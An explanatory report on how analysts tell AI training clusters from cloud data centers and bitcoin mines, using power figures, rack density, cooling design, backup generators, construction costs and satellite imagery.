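# Telling AI Training Clusters Apart from Cloud Data Centers and Bitcoin Mines

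## What cloud data centers, AI training clusters and bitcoin mines do

A data center is a building, or a group of buildings, that houses many computers and supplies them with electricity, cooling and network connections. Most data centers run everyday internet services such as websites, email, online banking and video. Some hold chips specialized for artificial intelligence (AI). Bitcoin mines are simpler facilities, full of machines that repeat one calculation over and over to earn digital currency. Large sites of all three kinds draw tens to hundreds of megawatts (MW), as much as a medium-sized city, and they can look alike from the road, with long low buildings, a fence, a substation and rows of cooling equipment. Anyone who wants to know how much AI computing power exists, and where it is, has to tell them apart, usually from outside and without the owner's help.

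The work each kind of facility does determines how disruptive an interruption is, how concentrated the heat is, how much data the machines exchange and how close to users they need to be.

### Cloud data centers

A cloud data center runs mostly ordinary servers and storage for many customers and uses. At any moment its computers handle a huge number of small jobs, most of them unrelated. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023), a survey of the industry, lists uses including file storage, public services, messaging, trading, office software, games and streaming, with machine learning near the end of the list.

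Customers expect these services at all hours, so operators design the data centers around uptime (the share of time a service is available). Even a minor interruption can cost a large cloud provider hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, according to Pilz and Heim. Operators therefore install spare power and cooling systems, batteries that take over when the grid fails, and diesel generators for longer outages. Many operators also pay more for land and power near a large city, because people notice delay in a game or a video call, but rarely opened archives can be kept in the countryside. Cooling is less of a problem, since the servers spread their heat over many racks (the cabinets that hold them) and moving air can usually carry it away.

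Cloud data centers have some flexibility in when and where they run their work. *Characterizing Large Loads* (Fitzmaurice, Tacke and colleagues, 2025), Idaho National Laboratory's classification of big electricity users, describes a hypothetical 400 MW cloud center whose operator responds to grid trouble by postponing non-urgent computing and sending more important work to the company's sites in other regions.

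### AI training clusters

An AI training cluster is a large group of AI chips linked by a fast network so that they can train one model together. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model in many small steps until its outputs fit the training data. One chip would take far too long, so developers split each step across thousands. The chips must exchange results before the next step begins, so a slow connection or a failed chip can hold up all the others. *Nuclear fusion for AI* (2026), a paper on power supply for data centers, likens such sites to large supercomputers.

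A training cluster's internal network has to move a lot of data with very little delay, which favors packing the chips close together. Close packing concentrates heat, which favors liquid cooling. The connection to the outside world matters less because users aren't waiting for responses during training. A developer can therefore build far from any city if power is available, although a training run that spans several data centers needs high-capacity links between them.

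Sources disagree about how much interruption a training cluster can bear. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) compares training to a large and fairly firm industrial load, with thousands of chips at or near full power for days to months. *Nuclear fusion for AI* also rates training sites as much less flexible than cloud ones. Fitzmaurice and colleagues class their example, a 1.5-gigawatt training center, as flexible because its scheduling software can queue or delay jobs. The two views are probably compatible, since an operator can save a run's progress, stop, and resume later, but seldom has reason to. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that AI hardware for one megawatt cost about $32 million and a year's electricity for it about $1 million. At those costs, switching off to avoid a high power price saves little and leaves expensive chips idle.

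Once a model is trained, the same kinds of chips can run it to answer requests, which is called inference. The load then rises and falls with user demand over the day and the week, and even short delays matter. In these respects, inference is more like cloud computing than like training. An "AI data center" is a site that runs chips specialized for AI, whether for training, inference or both.

### Bitcoin mines

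Bitcoin transactions are recorded in a public ledger, the blockchain, and miners compete to add the next block. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026) describes how they do this. A machine takes the data of a proposed block, inserts an arbitrary number, and computes a hash, a string of characters that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. If the hash begins with enough zeros, the miner publishes the block and collects new bitcoin plus transaction fees. If it doesn't, the machine tries another number. The network adjusts the difficulty so that a new block appears about every ten minutes. A bitcoin mine is a site full of chips that can only compute these hashes.

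Each guess is independent of the others, so the machines in a mine don't need to exchange data with each other. Miners do join pools to share costs and rewards, but this takes very little data. If the power fails, the owner loses only the guesses that the machines would have made during the outage. The owner can therefore skip most of the backup equipment, and cooling can be as basic as fans that pull outside air through a shed. This makes mines much cheaper to build. Industry experts told Pilz and Heim of mines that cost as little as $0.5 million per megawatt, compared with $5 million to $15 million for the infrastructure of a typical data center.

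Electricity is a bitcoin mine's main running cost, so miners go where it is cheap. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) describes mines next to underused power plants, hydroelectric dams and gas wells whose waste gas would otherwise be burned off. Individual sites can hold 10,000 to 20,000 machines, and the largest about 100,000. Operators often stack the machines in containers, so they can move fairly easily when a cheap supply runs out. They also switch off load when power is expensive or the grid is short of it, which is called curtailment. The hypothetical 150 MW mine in Fitzmaurice and colleagues can do this within seconds to minutes.

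| | Cloud data center | AI training cluster | Bitcoin mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Many unrelated jobs for many customers | One job split across thousands of chips | Independent guesses, repeated without end |
| Uptime | Very high, since users notice outages | High, since idle chips are expensive | Low, since a stop loses no work |
| Cooling | Moderate, mostly by air | Heavy and concentrated, often by liquid | Basic, often outside air and fans |
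| Network inside the site | Ordinary | Extremely fast | Minimal |
| Network to the outside | Fast, with short delays | Enough capacity to move data; delay matters little | Minimal |
| Location | Often near users | Wherever a very large power supply exists | Wherever power is cheapest |

These are pure types, and a single kind of evidence may not show the differences between them. For example, Fitzmaurice and colleagues classify loads by their size, steadiness and flexibility as seen by the grid operator, and their cloud center and bitcoin mine fall into the same class.

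### How to state a site's power

Analysts usually measure these sites in megawatts because owners rarely publish how many chips they have. But "power" can mean several different quantities.

IT power is the power that reaches the computing equipment, without cooling and other overhead. Gross power is what a utility has agreed to supply to the site, whatever the owner uses it for. Leasable power matters in colocation, the business of renting out space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own computers; it is the part of a site's power that the landlord can rent to such a customer. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) links the computers to the rest of the facility:

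PUE = total facility power ÷ IT power

Suppose a utility has agreed to supply 130 MW and the owner constructs an AI building with a PUE of 1.3. The site can support 130 ÷ 1.3 = 100 MW of IT power, and the other 30 MW goes to cooling, electrical losses and other overhead. If the owner keeps 20 MW of the IT power for its own machines, 80 MW is left to lease. The site can correctly be described as 130 MW, 100 MW or 80 MW, depending on which power is counted.

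The example's PUE of 1.3 is realistic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which presents a public database of large AI sites, gives it as the typical ratio. The current version of the database lists 96 AI data centers with 15.1 gigawatts (GW) of IT power and 19.6 GW of total facility power. Mines have less overhead. The Congressional Research Service notes that a widely used Cambridge index of bitcoin's electricity use assumes a PUE between 1.01 and 1.20. At 1.05, the example's 130 MW connection would support about 124 MW of mining machines, so an owner who replaces them with AI hardware ends up with less IT power on the same connection.

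Confusing a site's IT power with its total power leads to wrong chip counts. Pilz and Heim estimate 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s, the Nvidia AI chip that many analysts use as a unit of computing power. At that rate, a site with 100 MW of IT power and 130 MW of total power can support about 78,000 H100s. Treating the total as IT power raises the count to 102,000. Multiplying the total, which already includes cooling, by the PUE overstates the site's power at 169 MW. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) avoids counting cooling twice by applying a PUE only where its estimate started from the computing equipment. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centers typically use 60–80% of their power capacity on average.

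### Three questions that people run together

"Is this an AI site?" can mean at least three things.

AI training clusters and cloud data centers can share owners, building designs, substations and backup generators, but they differ in their chips. Pilz and Heim warn that AI clusters can be hard to tell from general-purpose ones without knowing which hardware is inside, since both use similar buildings and servers.

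AI training clusters differ much more from bitcoin mines than from cloud data centers in their needs for backup power, cooling and networks, which gives an observer more evidence for telling them apart. But an identification can become outdated, because mining companies have been converting sites to AI hosting, keeping the land and the grid connection while replacing the machines.

Whether a cluster is used for training or other AI work is the hardest of the three questions to answer from outside, because the chips and the building may be identical. The difference is in the software, which an operator can change without moving any racks. Pilz and Heim observed in 2023 that companies typically used the same clusters for training and inference.

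A site shown not to be a bitcoin mine could still be a cloud data center rather than an AI training cluster. Even if the site is confirmed to hold AI chips, they could be running existing models or doing other work instead of training.

Groups that track computing power mainly need to distinguish AI data centers from cloud data centers and bitcoin mines. In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that 13 American sites had about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or about 15% of all those delivered worldwide, so mistakenly counting one large cloud campus or mine as AI would noticeably distort the total. Epoch AI defines an AI data center by its hardware and counts experiments, training and deployment together, so its totals don't depend on whether a site trains models or runs them for users.

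Grid planners care about how large loads behave. The *Large Loads FAQ* from NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, counts cryptocurrency mines and both conventional and AI data centers among the new large loads, many of whose developers want to connect faster than factories did in the past. The *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* from Texas RE, NERC's regional counterpart in Texas, warns of sudden drops and oscillations in demand from such sites. Planners would like to know whether to expect a mine that switches off on request or a training center whose draw, in an example from Fitzmaurice and colleagues, can change by 10% to 70% of peak capacity within minutes.

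Designers of international agreements to limit AI development have the most demanding requirements for telling these sites apart. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines what enforcing such an agreement would take, including finding undeclared sites. Inspectors would have to distinguish AI chips from everything else that draws power and then, if the rules allowed some uses and banned others, determine what those chips were doing.

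### Mixed sites

Many real sites are not purely one type. Pilz and Heim found that data centers devoted exclusively to AI training were uncommon, and judged it infeasible to divide the industry into AI and non-AI parts. By contrast, *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) reports that companies commonly build AI data centers for either training or inference. Construction in the three years between the two papers may explain much of the difference. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), a paper on designing data centers and grids together, estimates that there are a few dozen training sites and hundreds each for traditional computing and inference.

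Still, a company may build a site for one purpose and later use it for another. Fitzmaurice and colleagues note that one data center may provide several services or switch its main one. Xie and colleagues allow for this by including mixed-use facilities in their "AI-oriented" class if there is support for AI deployment or AI-oriented infrastructure. That is sensible, but it means we can't treat the full electrical capacity of a site in that class as AI capacity.

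### How many look-alikes there are

Most data centers are too small to confuse with a large AI cluster. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) puts most traditional data centers at around 1–2 MW or less. Pilz and Heim estimated in July 2023 that the world had 10,000 to 30,000 data centers, of which 335 to 1,325 were above 10 MW, with 70% confidence in each range. Ten megawatts of IT power is enough for roughly 7,800 H100s.

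The number of large data centers has grown since Pilz and Heim's estimate. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* counts 1,360 large data centers run by the biggest cloud and internet companies at the end of 2025, with 48% of world capacity. The two counts aren't exactly comparable, because Synergy selects data centers by operator and Pilz and Heim select them by megawatts, but Synergy's count exceeds the top of the older range even though it leaves out other companies' sites. Synergy's *Synergy Reports that U.S. Data Center Capacity Will Continue to Balloon* (2026) puts the known pipeline at almost 1,500 more large data centers, nearly half of them in the United States.

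The standard figure for American bitcoin mines comes from a February 2024 EIA study, which identified 137 sites. EIA knew the maximum electricity use of only 101 of them, which totaled about 10,275 MW, an average of about 102 MW each. Later writers, including Koopmanschap and Barten, mistakenly attribute that total to all 137 sites. The list of sites was also incomplete, because EIA compiled it from trade publications, company reports, news articles and similar sources.

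Nobody has properly updated it. EIA began a mandatory survey of miners in early 2024 but withdrew it on March 1 after legal proceedings with mining companies. As of April 2026, EIA had not tried again, according to the Congressional Research Service. The best hint of what has happened since comes from Texas, where developers had asked by December 2025 to connect about 226 GW of large loads. Data centers made up roughly 73% of that and mines another 9%, or about 20 GW. Developers may never build much of this requested load.

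Official statistics on data centers are also at an early stage. In March 2026, EIA (2026) launched voluntary pilot surveys after identifying 196 companies with data centers in Texas, Washington state and the Washington, DC area. The agency's administrator told Senator Elizabeth Warren in an April letter that the questions cover the type of data center and its PUE. EIA (2026) plans to follow the pilots with a mandatory survey.

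Aluminum smelters, chip factories, paper mills and large hospital campuses can also draw 10 MW around the clock, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a load's size alone does not identify AI.

In the largest attempt to sort data centers, Xie and colleagues assembled an inventory of 9,946 facilities worldwide and found that published records rarely show whether a site mainly serves AI or something else. They searched for direct evidence and found 451 candidates, of which 181 met the standard for AI-specific or AI-optimized deployment. They left the question open where they found no such evidence, because a site may run AI without leaving any public trace of it.

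## Power density, liquid cooling and backup power in engineering documents

Engineering documents fill part of the gap that Xie and colleagues found in public records. Chip makers publish the power and cooling their systems need, equipment suppliers publish reference designs (complete data center plans that customers can adapt), and public companies describe their sites to investors. Most of these documents cover a type of facility rather than a particular address, and the design a supplier recommends may differ from what anyone built. Observers can still learn from them which equipment to expect, and so how much to infer when a permit or photograph shows that equipment at a real site.

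### Rack density

Rack density is the electric power that one server rack draws, in kilowatts (kW). Core Scientific, an American bitcoin miner that is converting its sites to AI hosting, says in its annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*) that traditional business and cloud deployments have run at about 5 to 15 kW per rack. It says AI and similar workloads increasingly need 50 kW or more, and a growing number of deployments exceed 100 kW. Core Scientific has a reason to stress the difference because it sells high-density space, but suppliers' specifications also show it.

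Low power density in the racks doesn't rule out AI. For years Nvidia mainly sold AI chips in servers that held eight each, and the owner decided how many servers to put in a rack. *Advancements in AI Factory with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra and Future Outlook* (Young, 2025) describes a rack of four B300 servers that draws up to 60 kW. Each server is rated at 14.5 kW, so an owner who put only one in each rack would stay within Core Scientific's range for ordinary computing.

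Nvidia's larger systems leave the owner less choice because they come as whole racks of 72 chips wired together. Vertiv's *AI-optimized infrastructure for every industry* lists the GB200 version at 130 kW per rack and its successor, the GB300, at 142 kW. Schneider Electric's *7,392 kW, Tier III, ANSI, Chilled Water, Liquid-cooled AI Clusters (NVIDIA GB200)*, a reference design for a hall with three clusters of 1,152 chips each, allows 132 kW per rack.

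Figures for the current rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, vary more. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* specifies cooling for 227 kW per rack, and GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* lists a draw of up to 240 kW. Nvidia puts 40,000 of the chips in a 100 MW site, or 180 kW per 72-chip rack. This figure is probably lower because suppliers size equipment for a rack's maximum draw, while the 180 kW is a share of a whole site's power budget, and the site's racks won't all peak together. Vertiv already offers designs for 269 kW and 500 kW per rack.

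| Nvidia system | Power per rack | Cooling | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 servers | 20–40 kW | Air | Vertiv |
| B200 servers | 40–58 kW | Air | Vertiv |
| B300 servers | Up to 60 kW | Air | Young; Vertiv |
| GB200 NVL72 | 130–132 kW | Mostly liquid, some air | Vertiv; Schneider Electric |
| GB300 NVL72 | 142 kW | Mostly liquid, some air | Vertiv |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 227–240 kW | Liquid | Supermicro; GIGABYTE |

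These are figures for the densest racks in the room. Schneider Electric's hall has 48 AI racks at 132 kW and 48 networking racks at 22 kW, for an average of 77 kW. Multiplying 132 kW by all 96 racks would give 12,672 kW, 71% more than the hall's 7,392 kW of IT power.

Rack power density is good evidence for telling AI from cloud computing, but much weaker evidence for telling AI from mining, at least below about 100 kW. Bitcoin mines usually keep their machines on open shelves. A typical air-cooled mining machine draws roughly 3 to 3.5 kW, so a frame of four shelves with four machines each draws about 50 kW, which is well above an ordinary cloud rack and close to a rack of B300 servers. Core Scientific also tells investors that its mines already required infrastructure for high power density.

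Rack density doesn't distinguish training from inference either. Nvidia sells the same Vera Rubin rack for both, promising that buyers can train a model with a quarter as many chips as before and run one at a tenth of the cost.

### Why air stops being enough

Nearly all the electricity that a rack draws turns into heat. In an air-cooled room, fans pull cool air through the servers and the air leaves warmer. How much heat it removes depends on how much air passes through and how far its temperature rises:

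heat removed (kW) ≈ 1.2 × airflow (cubic meters per second) × temperature rise (°C)

The 1.2 is the energy, in kilojoules, needed to warm a cubic meter of air by 1°C. If the air may warm by 15°C as it passes through, a 10 kW rack needs about 0.6 cubic meters of air per second, which is a gentle draft across its front. A 132 kW rack needs 7.3 cubic meters per second. If its front measures 1.2 square meters, the air has to move at about 6 meters per second through narrow gaps between the electronics.

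Engineers can extend air cooling somewhat, but each method has a drawback. Fan power rises roughly with the cube of the airflow, so doubling the airflow takes about eight times the power. Colder air helps, but chilling it takes electricity. Bigger metal heat sinks on the chips and spreading the chips over more racks also help, but both take up space. Distance is also a problem for training clusters. Nvidia's *White Space Infrastructure*, a guide to laying out clusters of H100s, warns that cable length limits how far apart the racks can be.

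No single rack density marks the limit of air cooling. Vertiv's designs for new buildings use air alone up to 60 kW per rack, and one of its designs for refitting older rooms does so up to 80 kW. Other Vertiv designs use liquid from about 70 kW, and all of its designs at 100 kW or more use it. Some racks use both air and liquid. The B300 rack that Young describes can have a liquid-cooled rear door, which removes heat from the air as it leaves the rack. With these doors, water pipes run to every rack even though the servers are air-cooled.

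### How liquid carries the heat outdoors

For the same rise in temperature, water carries about 3,500 times as much heat as an equal volume of air. Direct liquid cooling takes advantage of this by running liquid through metal plates mounted on the chips. In Schneider Electric's GB200 design, the heat travels from chip to outdoor air in four steps:

1. Coolant enters the plates on the chips at 40°C (104°F), absorbs their heat and leaves at 54°C (129°F).
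2. Pipes take the warm coolant to a coolant distribution unit, a cabinet where the heat passes into a separate loop of building water. The two liquids never mix, which protects the narrow channels on the chips from dirt in the larger system.
3. The building water enters this cabinet at 37°C (99°F) and leaves at 47°C (117°F).
4. Pumps send the building water to fluid coolers outdoors, where fans blow air across pipes that contain it. When the outdoor temperature exceeds 32°C (90°F), the coolers also evaporate some water to cool the incoming air.

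In this design, liquid removes about 115 kW of heat from each AI rack, or 87% of the total. That takes about 2 liters of coolant per second at the temperatures above.

The other 13% goes into the room's air. That is about 17 kW per rack, more than a traditional rack's total heat output. With the networking racks included, air must remove about 1,900 kW, a quarter of the hall's heat, so the building needs a second cooling system with large fans, colder water and chillers (refrigeration machines). Vertiv's GB300 design has a similar split of 77% liquid and 23% air cooling. Vera Rubin racks are simpler to cool because Nvidia uses only liquid and has removed the fans from their computing trays.

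The water temperature given in a document is better evidence of liquid-cooled chips than a mention of water cooling, because many ordinary data centers use chilled water to cool their air. Schneider Electric's *Reference Design 65* (2018) supplies water at 15°C (59°F), which requires refrigeration in warm weather. Cold plates can use much warmer water, which outside air can cool without a chiller for most or all of the year. Nvidia specifies water at up to 45°C (113°F) for Vera Rubin. An equipment list with a supply temperature near 40°C is therefore strong evidence of liquid-cooled chips. The water temperature also affects which cooling units are visible from above.

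### Liquid-cooled mines and air-cooled AI

Bitcoin mines can also use liquid cooling. Some miners use immersion cooling, submerging their machines in tanks of liquid that doesn't conduct electricity, so that they can run the chips harder or operate in hot places. Manufacturers also sell mining machines with water-cooled plates, much like those on AI chips. In both cases, pumps carry the heat to a heat exchanger and then to fans outdoors, so the outdoor equipment can resemble an AI site's. Core Scientific mentions that its mines required "specialized cooling systems".

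Documents about a building's interior can usually show whether it is a Bitcoin mine. Immersion tanks suggest mining, although some owners of ordinary servers use them too. Networking equipment is better evidence. Half the racks in Schneider Electric's AI hall hold only networking equipment, whereas a mine needs very little because its machines exchange almost no data. A plan with both liquid-cooled racks and rows of networking racks is very unlikely to be for a mine. It could still be for a scientific supercomputer, which needs dense racks and a fast network for many of the same reasons as an AI cluster.

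Air-cooled buildings can hold AI too. Every eight-chip system in the table above has an air-cooled design. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet they can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors, according to *Methodology*, Epoch AI's account of how it studies sites for its database. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as power density rises, but for buildings from before about 2025, air cooling is weak evidence that a site doesn't hold AI.

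### Backup power

Engineers describe redundancy relative to N, the amount of equipment needed. An N design has just enough equipment, N+1 has one spare unit, and 2N has a complete duplicate. Large data centers often use a cheaper arrangement that Vertiv calls "4 to make 3", in which any three of the four power paths can carry the full load.

Schneider Electric's GB200 design has four power paths that can each deliver 3 MW, so three of them provide 9 MW for the hall's 7.4 MW of computers. If the grid fails, batteries carry the full load for five minutes while diesel generators start. The cooling system has its own backups, because chips at this density would quickly overheat if the coolant stopped. The coolant distribution units and pumps run on separate batteries, and the outdoor coolers and chillers have two power supplies, either of which is sufficient. Storage tanks hold a combined 15,000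 gallons of water, enough for another five minutes of cooling.

Other AI designs have much more or much less backup equipment. Vertiv's *AI Reference Design #007*, for 6.2 MW of computers, duplicates the whole power system. Its *AI Reference Design #0019*, for 1.2 MW, is rated N overall (no spare equipment), although the battery backup for its cooling system has a spare unit. Both are for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. An owner who mainly trains models may reasonably choose the cheaper option, since a training run can resume from saved progress after an outage. An outage does more harm to an owner who serves paying users, but the same hardware can do either job, so one can't infer from limited backup that a site is used for training.

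Backup generators are nevertheless among the better ways to tell data centers from mines. Outages cost miners little, so they gain little from generators and can buy cheaper power that the supplier may interrupt. Core Scientific has both firm and interruptible supply contracts. Texas Senate Bill 6, enacted in June 2025, requires customers above 75 MW to have either backup generation or the ability to reduce their load in a grid emergency, and miners can meet that requirement without generators by switching off.

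Enough backup generators to power the whole site are strong evidence against a pure Bitcoin mine, but they don't help distinguish AI from cloud. Their absence is harder to interpret than it used to be. Epoch AI finds that backup capacity often matches a data center's peak load but is sometimes much lower, increasingly so at the largest AI sites. Estimating a site's size by adding up its generators would therefore be roughly right for a typical cloud campus but could badly underestimate a new AI one.

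Generator orders at a former Bitcoin mine can be an early sign of conversion to AI use. Core Scientific reports waits of 12 to 18 months or longer for some generators, transformers and advanced cooling systems, so an owner usually has to order them long before any AI chips arrive.

Some newer electrical equipment is more specific to AI. Thousands of chips working in step can raise and lower their power draw together, and designers now add hardware to absorb the swings. Young's B300 racks and Vera Rubin racks both contain large capacitors (devices that store and release electricity very quickly). Siemens includes battery storage that can interact with the grid in its design for a Vera Rubin site with about 103 MW of IT power. Unrelated cloud jobs and independent mining machines don't cause swings on this scale, so capacitors in every rack are good evidence that a site is built for AI rather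 than cloud computing or mining. They don't show that the site is used for training, because Siemens attributes the swings to large-scale inference as well. Batteries alone are weaker evidence of AI, because a site may have them just to lower its electricity bill.

### Weight and cost

AI racks use a lot of power and are also heavy. A GB200 rack weighs 1.36 metric tons (3,000 pounds), according to TechRadar's *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like*, which is 375 pounds per square foot if it stands on about 8 square feet. Sixteen air-cooled mining machines at roughly 15 kilograms each weigh about a quarter of a ton in total, plus the shelves. Structural drawings that show unusually strong floors therefore suggest AI rather than mining. Drawings without such floors don't rule out AI, though, because a thick concrete slab at ground level may support AI racks without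 special work.

Cost separates mines from data centers more clearly. Epoch AI models the cost of an AI data center at $38 million per megawatt of IT power, with $12 million for the building, land and utility works and $26 million for servers and networking. The $12 million alone is 24 times the $0.5 million per megawatt reported to Pilz and Heim for the cheapest mines. A permit or loan that implies construction costs of $10 million per megawatt is very unlikely to be for a mine.

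The same $10 million would not distinguish AI sites from cloud data centers, because Epoch AI's $12 million falls within the $5 million to $15 million that Pilz and Heim gave for typical data centers. AI sites are exceptionally expensive mostly because of their chips, which the tenant often buys and which the landlord's construction budget may omit. An analyst who confuses IT power with total facility power will also be off by about a quarter, since Epoch AI's $38 million per megawatt of IT power is equivalent to about $30 million per megawatt of total facility power.

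### An example of power per floor area

Outsiders rarely know a site's rack density, but they can often find its total power and measure its buildings. Dividing the power by the building area gives a rough substitute. In *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026) calculated an average of 151 watts per square foot, after removing outliers, for large American sites run by or for the biggest cloud and internet companies. The power includes cooling and other overhead, and the area covers the whole building.

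Schneider Electric's GB200 design makes a useful comparison because its power and area are both documented. It has a peak facility power of 10,500 kW and an overall space of 37,774 square feet:

10,500,000 watts ÷ 37,774 square feet ≈ 278 watts per square foot

That is 1.8 times the hyperscale average, a surprisingly small difference given that its AI racks draw around ten times as much power as traditional ones.

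This is because racks take up little of the building. The computer hall covers 5,486 square feet, or 15% of the total, and has about 1,350 watts of IT power per square foot. Most of the remaining space presumably goes to electrical and cooling equipment, which depends on the amount of power rather than on how tightly the racks are packed. With ordinary 10 kW racks, the same facility would need 739 racks instead of 96. If each rack took up as much floor as before and the supporting space stayed the same, the building would grow to about 74,500 square feet. Average rack density would fall almost eightfold, but the building's density would only halve, to 141 watts per square foot, which is close to the average that Guidi and colleagues found.

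Cloud buildings vary too widely in power density for a twofold difference to be enough to tell them apart from AI training clusters. Guidi and colleagues report the range for the middle half of their sites in each of three climate groups. Converted to watts per square foot, the ranges are 108 to 195 for 276 sites with hot summers, 97 to 238 for 98 sites in cold climates, and 111 to 163 for 13 sites that are hot all year. The GB200 design, at 278, is above all three ranges, but a quarter of the cold-climate sites exceed 238, and some probably exceed 278. If the upper half of each group follows a lognormal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), about 9% of all the sites are at least as dense as the GB200 design.

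Less extreme AI buildings overlap much more with ordinary cloud data centers in power density. Schneider Electric's *3818 kW, Tier III, NAM, Chilled Water, Liquid-Cooled & Air-Cooled AI Clusters*, a purpose-built AI design for racks of up to 73 kW, fits 3,818 kW of IT power into 32,920 square feet. That is 116 watts per square foot before cooling and other overhead. If its ratio of total to IT power were the same as the GB200 design's, the total would be about 165 watts per square foot, well inside the middle half of the two larger groups.

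The comparison has several weaknesses. Guidi and colleagues couldn't tell AI sites from general-purpose ones, so some of their densest buildings may be AI sites. Where they lacked a recorded floor area, they used the area of the building's outline, which makes a multistory data center look denser than it is. Schneider Electric doesn't define "overall space". If that space includes outdoor equipment, the density of the building alone is higher than 278 watts.

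Guidi and colleagues also excluded cryptocurrency mines, so their figures can't be used to estimate how dense mines are. A mine with 50 kW frames and few supporting rooms could easily match the power density of the GB200 design. An observer who finds 300 watts per square foot has a reason to think a site is an AI cluster rather than a cloud data center, but still has to check for generators, networking equipment and high construction costs before ruling out a mine.

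## What satellite photographs show and what they leave open

Backup generators, substations and much of a data center's cooling equipment usually stand outdoors, where an observer can look for them in satellite photographs. The racks, chips and internal network are under a roof. The photographs are therefore fairly good evidence of how much power a site can use, but poor evidence of what kind of computer uses it.

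### Resolution and cost

The resolution of a satellite photograph is the width of ground that one pixel covers. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with 10-meter pixels and pass over each place every five days, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Using Satellite Imagery for Data Center and Land Use Tracking* (2026). At that resolution, a hall 200 meters long and 50 meters wide is 20 pixels by 5. An analyst can see when a builder clears the land or puts on a roof, but a 12-meter generator is only a single pixel.

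Analysts need high-resolution images to recognize equipment, and they usually have to buy them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study of how to read photographs of these sites, recommends a resolution of at least 50 centimeters, which makes a 12-meter generator 24 pixels long. Counting the small fans on a cooling unit takes 30 centimeters or better, because a one-meter fan is only two pixels wide at 50 centimeters. A recent image of this quality can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars, and clouds may hide the site.

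### Halls and sheds

A data center's main hall is usually the largest building on its site, with a flat or gently sloping roof that is often white or pale to reflect sunlight. Many warehouses also fit this description. The Federation of American Scientists suggests checking the edges of the building, because a large hall with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

Air-cooled bitcoin mines are more distinctive. Many consist of long, narrow metal sheds in parallel rows. Outside air enters through open or slatted sides, passes over the machines once, and leaves through large fans in the opposite wall or vents in the roof. Other mines are rows of shipping containers on gravel with transformers between them. Wall fans are hard to see from straight overhead, so an analyst using satellite photographs mostly has to rely on the shape and spacing of the sheds. Drones and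 airplanes can photograph walls at an angle and in finer detail, but as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, they need access to the airspace, which a government can refuse.

The halls of cloud and AI campuses differ much less. On either kind of campus, a developer may put up identical buildings one after another. Some AI halls weren't designed as data centers. Elon Musk's company xAI installed Colossus, its first large training cluster, in a former appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, so an observer who saw only the building would have had no reason to suspect AI.

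### Cooling equipment

Large data centers release heat through a few kinds of outdoor equipment. Cooling towers, which evaporate water, stand in rectangular clusters and have round fan openings several feet across. Air-cooled chillers are long boxes with many smaller fans on top. At the Stargate campus that OpenAI and Oracle use in Abilene, Texas, each chiller has 24 fans. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, so satellite photographs show only their cooling towers.

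Epoch AI uses this equipment to estimate a site's power. It collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and worked out how much heat a unit can remove given its type, its size and the number and diameter of its fans. Two formulas then convert cooling into power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from lights and power supplies. Epoch AI assumes that peak PUE, the PUE at maximum power, is 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, unless it has better information.

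A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how well this can work. It has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By industry convention, every 3 gallons per minute corresponds to 4,396 watts of cooling:

144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 MW

The two figures are within 1% of each other, but most estimates are less precise. Epoch AI expects its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, and the product specifications would allow errors of up to a factor of two.

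A megawatt of heat from cloud servers needs as much cooling as a megawatt from AI chips, so even a perfect estimate of a building's power wouldn't identify the computers inside. An analyst could instead divide the estimated power by the floor area and look for buildings with unusually high power per square foot. But an error of a factor of 1.4 could make the average large American cloud site appear to use 211 watts per square foot instead of 151, and Schneider Electric's GB200 design appear to use 199 instead of 278. The estimates can overlap even before allowing for the wide variation among cloud buildings.

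Cooling equipment is more useful for recognizing mines. A site with a 100 MW power connection and no cooling towers, chillers or other outdoor coolers is probably an air-cooled mine, although some Amazon buildings also fit that description. Liquid-cooled mines are harder to recognize because their rows of fan-topped coolers can look much like an AI campus's chillers.

### Generators and gas turbines

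Backup generators look like thin, pale rectangles in regular rows, usually close to the hall. Unlike cooling units, they have no fans on top. Mines have few or no generators, so long rows of them are the best visible evidence that a site is not just a mine. However, some of the largest AI campuses also have relatively few.

Mining containers, like generators, are long, pale boxes in neat rows, so a careless reader could mistake them for generators in a blurry image. Their surroundings help distinguish them, because generators stand beside a much larger building, while mining containers are often the largest structures on their part of the site.

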